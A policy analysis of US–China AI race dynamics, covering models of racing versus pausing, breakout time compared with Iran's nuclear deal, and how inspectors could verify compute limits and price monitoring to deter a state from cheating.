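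In the last column, racing and holding back now do equally well if the rival holds back. Racing still does better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, and on the argument that if one country raced, the other would be provoked to race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

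These arguments are not fully independent, since Dung also co-wrote the papers by Rendall and by Roussel. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

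Rivals may keep racing even when both want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if its rival did. When the firms cannot monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give up first.

### What a state does when it knows how close its rival is

Inspections and published test results may reveal how capable each side's AI is, and this knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that trade safety for speed. Each state has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and better performance improves its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability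 that it avoids a disaster that would hurt both states.

They compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. If capabilities are public and far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful. If they are public and close, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both states make large cuts.

The effect is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader's safety is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With the same enmity, it rises to 90 per cent if the gap is only 0.09 and falls to zero if the gap is 0.9 or more.

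Averaged over all possible gaps between the two sides, public information makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. In one example, public information makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. A race for a decisive advantage in AI could well be this decisive, particularly if progress came suddenly. Two evenly matched countries might then cut more corners after exchanging honest reports of their capabilities.

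Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the model with historical races. After the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months. In the missile race, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model only loosely, because the main danger in the missile race was war, not an accident with the technology.

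The model also understates how much the prospect of a shared catastrophe would restrain states. It values a disaster at 0 for each state, and at maximum enmity it gives a rival's safe victory the same value. A state that considers extinction much worse than defeat would take fewer risks than the model predicts. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which uses a related model, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

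### An estimate of the shared danger

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates what two countries could gain by pausing together. In its scenario, one country has AI that automates machine-learning engineering and another is six months behind. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race, and 27 per cent if both stop improving their AI for 12 months while continuing safety research.

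Both figures follow from assumed inputs. The most important is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from the leader's full-speed programme alone, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance were 25 per cent, the risk from a race would be only 28 per cent.

The results also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage, perhaps because that country then defends the world against the other's AI. If both countries' programmes run to completion instead, the risk from a race rises to 99 per cent. For a mutual pause, Gan reports the effect at 24 months, not 12, and the risk rises from 7 to 79 per cent. The pause loses most of its benefit because the follower continues a riskier programme after the leader finishes.

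If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the risk is 29 per cent, almost as low as with a mutual pause. In this scenario, the leader can therefore remove most of the danger without the follower's cooperation. It still needs that cooperation to avoid being overtaken, because the follower draws level after 12 months in Gan's catch-up model.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

A shared danger restrains a government only if that government believes the danger is real. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

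The same month, President Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that he thinks a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but this could reflect doubts about the technology or a lack of means as easily as fear of losing control.

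Two governments with the same values can want opposite things if they disagree about r. In the evenly matched example, a state prefers a mutual pause when r(1 + C) is at least 0.39. Suppose both governments set C at 5 and agree on how much racing improves the odds of winning. If one puts r at 15 per cent, its r(1 + C) is 0.9 and it wants to pause, while a government that puts r at 2 per cent has a value of 0.12 and would exploit the pause.

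The Manhattan Project shows how much the estimate of the danger matters. Some of its physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Katzke and Futerman recount, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Edward Teller privately urged delay for more calculations. Those calculations made the danger look improbable, and the test went ahead.

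A rival's belief about the danger is therefore a second unknown, alongside its intentions. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival would prefer mutual restraint even if AI were safe. It also sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival fears AI enough to want a mutual pause whatever its ambitions. If the two are independent, the chance that the rival wants a pause is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If new research then suggested that AI was safer, and the 50 per cent fell to 10, the total would fall to 0.37. A government that would pause only if the total were at least 0.5 would start competing again, although nobody's ambitions had changed.

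A government might also feign alarm to slow its rival. Suppose 90 per cent of alarmed governments would call for a pause, but so would 60 per cent of those that were not alarmed and merely wanted the other side to slow down. If the rival initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the government was alarmed, a call for a pause should raise that estimate only to 60 per cent.

The terms a government proposes are better evidence. A freeze on both programmes keeps the leader ahead, so a laggard that accepts one and keeps to it gives up its chance to catch up. A leader that proposes a freeze gives up less. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and a Chinese official who remembered this might see his call for a slowdown as a way to preserve an American lead. Critics in the United States similarly warn that government intervention could mainly protect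 the firms already in front.

Making AI safer could revive the race if racing remained as useful for winning. Suppose C is 5 and safety research reduces r from 15 to 5 per cent, while racing alone still gives a state an 82 per cent chance of winning. Then r(1 + C) falls from 0.9 to 0.3, below the 0.39 needed for a state to prefer a mutual pause, so a state that had wanted one would now rather race alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, the advantage gained by racing shrinks along with r. The required value falls to about 0.20, so the state would still prefer a mutual pause. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms in their model can keep improving their products within safe limits. That would matter less to governments that mainly want a lead over each other, since only one can have it.

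## How fast a breakout could succeed

Two governments that both want to pause AI development still have to consider what would happen if one cheated. A breakout means abandoning agreed restraint, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage before the other side can answer. Breakout time is how long it takes to gain that advantage. If a breakout would take twelve months and the other side would need two months to restart its own programme, the other side has to detect the cheating within the remaining ten months, called the response window.

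### Iran and the one-year buffer

Diplomats relied heavily on breakout time when they negotiated the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. By this they usually meant the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the proportion of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, to about 90 per cent. The time this takes depends on how much uranium a country has, how enriched it already is, and the number and quality of the centrifuges the country can run. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares these factors to sliders. Negotiators can allow a larger stockpile, for example, and still hold breakout time steady by cutting the number of centrifuges.

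Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. Its breakout time was then two to three months.

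US Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend Iran's breakout time to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised breakout time to about twelve months for the first ten years.

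The extra months would give other governments time to respond before Iran had the material. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumes that Iran would need about four weeks or less to break out before the world powers could respond. On that assumption, a one-year breakout time left a wide margin for slow diplomacy and mistaken estimates.

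The estimate covered only known facilities, so secret ones could have made the actual warning time much shorter. In 2015 the Washington Institute described a "sneak-out", in which Iran might make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finish enriching it at a small hidden one. But Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. Former American officials have said this could take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the total time to a bomb at two years. A single untested bomb would also have had little military value, and making several would have taken longer and raised the risk of detection.

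President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in May 2019. By June 2020 estimates of breakout time had fallen to three to six months. The State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. As the Arms Control Association points out, breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intentions. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the estimate had fallen to days.

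Iran had also learned to build and run better centrifuges. Salisbury CND's *Iran’s nuclear potential can be cut, but not eliminated* concludes that this expertise makes a one-year breakout time almost impossible to recreate. *Coming Up Short*, which compares the 2015 terms with a 2026 proposal for no enrichment and no stocks of enriched material, also stresses how much Iran's capabilities have improved. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* says that even if the agreement had survived, breakout time would have fallen after ten years as the limits on advanced centrifuges eased.

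### What an AI breakout would aim at

Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 25 kilograms of uranium used to measure nuclear breakout. The time needed to break out of an AI pause depends on the government's aim, which might be to pass its rival's frozen capability, open up a one-year lead, or reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The point at which the pause begins also matters. In Gan's scenario, a country at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The second half takes only about 3 more months, because better AI speeds up research. A country that paused at the halfway point would be in much the same position as Iran with its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

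After building a better model, a government would still have to turn it into weapons, intelligence or economic strength. That work might give the other side extra time, as building a bomb would have in Iran's case. But some uses, such as attacks on computer networks, might need very little preparation.

How long an AI breakout would take depends in large part on computing power. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, and argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in it. But the amount a single project can use matters more for a breakout than the national total. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, but estimates that Google has only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A government could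 shorten its breakout by pooling many companies' chips. At a ratio of five to one, China could have as much as a sixth of the world total, so a fully pooled Chinese project might rival Google's.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting some research as well as large training runs. A government could also speed up a breakout by moving its best researchers from several companies into one project.

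A follower can also gain capabilities from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The distinction matters during a pause because a leader that has stopped advancing produces nothing new to copy.

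### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

Gan's model shows how much difference copying makes. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader halts. Let δ be the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, and let a be the speed of the follower's own research. The gap then shrinks by a + δG each month, and G itself gets smaller all the time. The follower draws level after

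T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower at first gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it held. But by the time the gap is 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month and the total is 10. Near the end, the follower has almost nothing left to copy and gains about 3.4 points a month. The first half of the gap takes less than four months to close and the second half more than eight, so a six-month lead gives about twelve months of safety.

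Scher and his co-authors are less optimistic. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. The formula also gives about six months for a follower that does all its own research at a steady speed.

Evidence about copying could help settle which figure is nearer the truth, but Gan's twelve-month catch-up time is not such evidence because it is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion the two figures imply. In the simple formula, diffusion would have to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. For the follower still to need twelve months, that share would have to be 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for a pause to be safe for a year.

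A follower that decided to break out might also speed up its own research. Gan assumes that a project with four times the computing power does research twice as fast. If the follower in the example quadrupled its computing power by pooling chips, its own research would add 6.8 points a month, and it would catch up after about eight months instead of twelve.

The leader can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by protecting its work. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the rate of diffusion raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

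### How the response window shrinks

To keep its lead, the leader must detect a breakout and restart in less time than the follower needs to catch up. If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the time left in the pause must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time instead. This condition gets harder to meet in a mutual pause, even if both sides comply fully.

A follower that cheats later catches up faster because both countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats after two years starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but has four times the research capacity. Its catch-up time falls only by about half because diffusion does not speed up with its computing power.

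The table adds a two-month restart to Gan's catch-up times. The right-hand columns show a follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, Gan's main case | Response window | Catch-up time, equal computing power | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 6.61 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
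| 24 | 5.74 | 3.74 | 1.2 | None |

A follower with equal computing power that broke out at the start would need only 4.4 months to catch up, because the leader made the same progress over the past six months with fewer chips than the follower has now. If the follower broke out two years later, it would overtake the leader before the leader could restart, even if the leader detected the breakout on the first day.

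A fixed rule for inspections can therefore become useless even if inspectors meet it. Suppose an agreement requires them to find any breakout within a year, which seems adequate when catching up takes a year. If the follower cheats a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the requirement, but the follower caught up more than a month earlier. Tests of each country's public models would give no warning, since the gap between them would not have changed. Gan suggests a detection deadline that tightens over time, or an earlier scheduled end to the pause. Limiting new chips would also slow the decline in catch-up time, since growing computing power causes it.

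Much of this resembles the Iranian case, but Iran's breakout time fell sharply because the United States left the agreement and Iran then exceeded its limits. In Gan's model, breakout time falls even while both governments keep their commitments, so a state could become more exposed to its rival each month.

Most of these figures depend much more on forecasts of how fast computing power will grow and how well research can use it than on how long the final stretch of AI development takes. When Gan doubles that stretch from 18 months to 36, catch-up time after two years of pausing rises only from 5.74 months to 5.80. The model leaves out sudden discoveries, however, and a new algorithm that greatly sped up a follower's research could shorten all of these times.

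### Would overtaking be decisive?

In the main calculation, Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability. This is a large assumption, and Gan acknowledges that the paper's physical model does not establish it.

In one of Gan's examples, the two countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower cheats from the first day. The cheating goes undetected throughout the pause, and the follower passes the leader after 12 months. But the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6, so the breakout fails if its aim was to get there first.

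The breakout would succeed only if the follower could use its temporary lead. The follower would have the most capable AI for about two years, and might use it to break into the leader's computer systems or develop new weapons. But a follower that has only just caught up does not yet have that lead, and the leader would still have its armed forces and nuclear weapons. The twelve-month estimate of breakout time may therefore be too short. It could also be too long, if a follower could do serious damage with AI somewhat behind the leader's.

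The example also depends on the follower's research being very slow once it has nothing left to copy. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, the pace that 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. A Chinese project that pooled chips from many companies could have far more computing power than that. Gan's equations imply that, without copying anything, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would complete the whole course in about 20 months, and one with a fifth as much would take about 30, so either would finish before a 36-month pause ended.

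Overtaking is an even worse measure when the two sides start level, because either could pass the other on the first day of a breakout. For that case, Gan estimates how long a cheating side would need to gain a decisive lead. If a decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, breakout time is 12 months at the start of the pause, falling to about 7 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. If the first six months' progress is enough, breakout time starts at 6 months and falls to 1.7 months after two years.

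The same measure applies if the leader cheats, and the follower has as much reason to worry about cheating as the leader does. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the follower would have less time to respond than the leader at every date after the start. After two years, the follower would have 3.9 months and the leader 5.74 months. An agreement that reassured only the leader would leave the follower exposed.

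### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead is uncertain, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months between 2023 and late 2025, with an average of seven. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

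Other measures suggest a much smaller gap. Stanford University's AI Index said in April 2026 that it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead that March. This may be consistent with the other estimates, since a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

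In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and companies had until then taken comfort in estimates that America led by six to twelve months. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind leading American models on offensive cyber tasks when American and British government institutes tested it. CAISI, the American institute, cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on a single set of 41 tasks. Still, a government worried about a breakout should probably care more about the cyber result than the coding one.

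By late November the lead seemed likely to grow. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

None of these figures is a breakout time. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters for a country considering a slowdown is what the gap would look like if it slowed down. In the simple formula, a seven-month lead gives seven months of safety if the follower copies nothing, and about fourteen if copying supplies 80 per cent of its progress. A four-month lead gives between four and eight months.

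Copying helps a follower stay close to a leader that keeps advancing, but a follower that depends on copying will slow down if the leader stops. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did well in some areas and badly in others. If Chinese developers do depend heavily on American models, the United States could pause for longer than the current gap suggests. But these comparisons cover only models that have been released or tested, and cannot show how fast China could move if its government pooled the country's chips and researchers in a secret project.

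## What it takes to detect cheating in time

If one side breaks an agreement to pause AI development, the other has to find out within the response window, which in the examples above ranged from ten months down to nothing. Most proposals would have inspectors look mainly for computing power, because thousands of specialised chips are easier to count than the other inputs to AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors can't account for electricity because it has too many other uses, and that algorithms and data take up almost no space.

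Baker and colleagues list four ways to cheat. A government could lie about what its declared chips are doing, openly do something forbidden and hope nobody notices, run extra work on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. A cheat would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of cheats who used any of the first three methods but only 20 per cent of those who used undeclared chips, they should expect to catch about 20 per cent overall, because cheats would use undeclared chips.

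### What inspectors could check, and what they would miss

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This would miss chips sold before tracking began. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

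To find those, inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them. A large data centre draws a lot of power and needs unusual cooling equipment, which satellites can see. The table shows how these signs fade as a cluster gets smaller, with size measured in H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips in cluster | Power, megawatts | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large | Years until it could do the work of 10,000 chips today |
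|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 335–1,325 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 | 4.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government worked hard to hide it. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

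The last column of the table assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past rate. In their proposed superintelligence treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. Work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. A single discovery could also bring a sudden drop. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

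Hiding slows a cheat down, because a secret project cannot use the chips that inspectors are watching. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a project with a tenth of a country's chips would work at about a third of full speed. Gan's catch-up times don't include this slowdown, so they may be too short for a breakout that relies on hidden chips. They fit better if the cheat can secretly use chips it has declared.

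To prevent that, inspectors would need records of what declared chips do. The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and anyone planning a run above 10²² would first have to submit the code and data for approval. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could check such records. They could re-run part of the declared work to see whether they got the same result, then check whether the declared work accounted for all the hours the chips had run. Power meters and taps on the cables between chips could help confirm the total.

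Records don't cover chips outside the system, and a small violation can fall within the margin of error. A government could also split a large training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would look capable of the run alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups could run existing models but not train a new one together. The treaty would go further and require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be monitored. Sixteen chips would need about two years to complete a banned run, but with a year's improvement in algorithms they could produce an equally capable model in about eight months.

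The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow such improvements, and checking compliance means watching people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could still miss a small, loyal team working on an idea that needed few chips to test. Relying on whistleblowers has the same weakness, since a small project has few people who might talk.

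Much of the equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they survey need years of development, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip-based ones until engineers make substantial progress. In the meantime, governments could rely more on inspectors stationed in the data centres. Their findings may also be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer access or a temporary shutdown. These steps would reduce the risk of restarting over a false alarm, but each would take up some of the time available to respond.

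### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Gan uses the agreement game to study whether two governments would buy enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating. They first agree on the intensity of monitoring, m, and pay for it in advance. Intensity is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout. Each government then either pauses or secretly breaks out. If the other side discovers a breakout within the response window, w, it restarts and both race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

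Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control over the future is worth another 4. The two countries expect to split that 4 equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

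| Outcome | Payoff before paying for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Breaking out successfully | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Pausing while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

With these payoffs both countries are greedy, and both would race without monitoring. Monitoring allows them to cooperate without any trust in each other, provided a breakout is likely enough to fail. The threat to restart the race is believable because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

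The chance that monitoring exposes nothing during the window is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

The chance of escaping detection therefore has to be no more than 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68, which gives a lower bound on monitoring:

m ≥ 0.383/w.

Each country also has to prefer the agreement to a race. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27m, so there is an upper bound too:

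m ≤ 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Some level of monitoring satisfies both bounds only if the window w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of any monitoring intense enough to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of cooperation.

Gan's main case assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the response window equals the time the follower needs to catch up. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 6.89 months after 18.9 months, the last point at which both governments would still agree to continue. At month 18, cooperation is worth 1.04 after subtracting the cost of monitoring, slightly more than a race. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with only 0.70, so both would rather race.

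| Change to the main case | Shortest breakout time that still allows cooperation, months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never possible |
| Both do equal safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never possible |
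| Both start level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended. Cheaper monitoring helps even more when the rivals are close. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost but not at half that cost.

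If the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so each country has less reason to cheat and can spend more on monitoring. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent.

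The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. In Gan's wider scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game, so the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart the race, and its threat would not be credible. Months of safety research would eventually make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation could last from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance, cooperation is so little better than racing that governments would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. The general result, that a shrinking window makes deterrence more expensive, is much more robust than any of these dates.

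### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection can be enough

At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters a breakout would take 31 months on average to expose one, and has only about a 32 per cent chance of exposing it within the 12-month window. That is enough to deter because a failed breakout is worth 1.5 less than cooperation, while a successful one is worth only 0.7 more. With a 68 per cent chance of success, the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 0.48.

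Governments can rely on such a small chance of detection to deter cheating only if each knows how much its rival values success. Suppose the rival secretly values a successful breakout at 5 instead of 3.2. Cheating is then worth about 3.7 on average, well above the 2.5 from cooperation, and monitoring would have to catch it in time in 62.5 per cent of cases to deter it. The government therefore still has to estimate its rival's intentions.

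How much this matters depends on how badly the deceived side fares. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is of this undeterred kind. With Gan's payoff of 0.6 for being overtaken, joining the agreement is worth about 1.5 after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for racing. If being overtaken meant ruin, valued at −20, joining would be worth only about 0.06 and the government would race.

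A government that feared ruin would therefore want a much better chance of catching a cheat in time. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, m would have to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause, six times what deterrence requires. That would cost each country 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperation. The most either country would pay for monitoring would give a 49 per cent chance of timely detection. Both would agree to a 90 per cent chance only if the price of monitoring fell by more than 70 per cent.

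### What inspectors might give away

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but a state also takes a risk by letting a rival monitor it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's arms visible enough to prove that it is complying, but not so visible that its security suffers. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming although each would be better off with a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states may arm.

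In AI, the danger of inspection depends on what inspectors see. A list of data centres could help a rival choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of what the chips do are more sensitive, because they include algorithms and model weights that a rival could steal. Theft could also defeat the purpose of inspection, since a follower that learned the leader's methods from its own inspectors could catch up faster and shorten the response window.

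The treaty would increase the danger of attack by gathering chips into fewer places. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because other countries could watch those sites more easily and disable them if their owner broke the agreement. But an owner that complied might still worry that a rival would disable its sites, and a country with only a few large data centres would have the most to fear. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger similarly notes that countries with small nuclear forces find it harder to allow monitoring and stay secure.

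Even a moderate loss of security from inspections could greatly shorten an agreement in Gan's game. If opening its sites to inspectors made each country 0.5 worse off, whatever happened afterwards, each would gain only 1.0 from cooperation, and the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 to about 10.3 months. Cooperation would end before month 6 instead of lasting to month 18.9.

Governments could reveal less to inspectors by letting machines examine the secrets. With a technology called Confidential Computing, two governments approve a program in advance, and the chip's security features ensure that only this program can read the encrypted models and data. The inspectors might see only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has used versions of this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. However,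 Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust security features in chips designed by an American company. Separate monitoring devices that both governments had examined might be more acceptable, but engineers haven't yet built and tested most of them.

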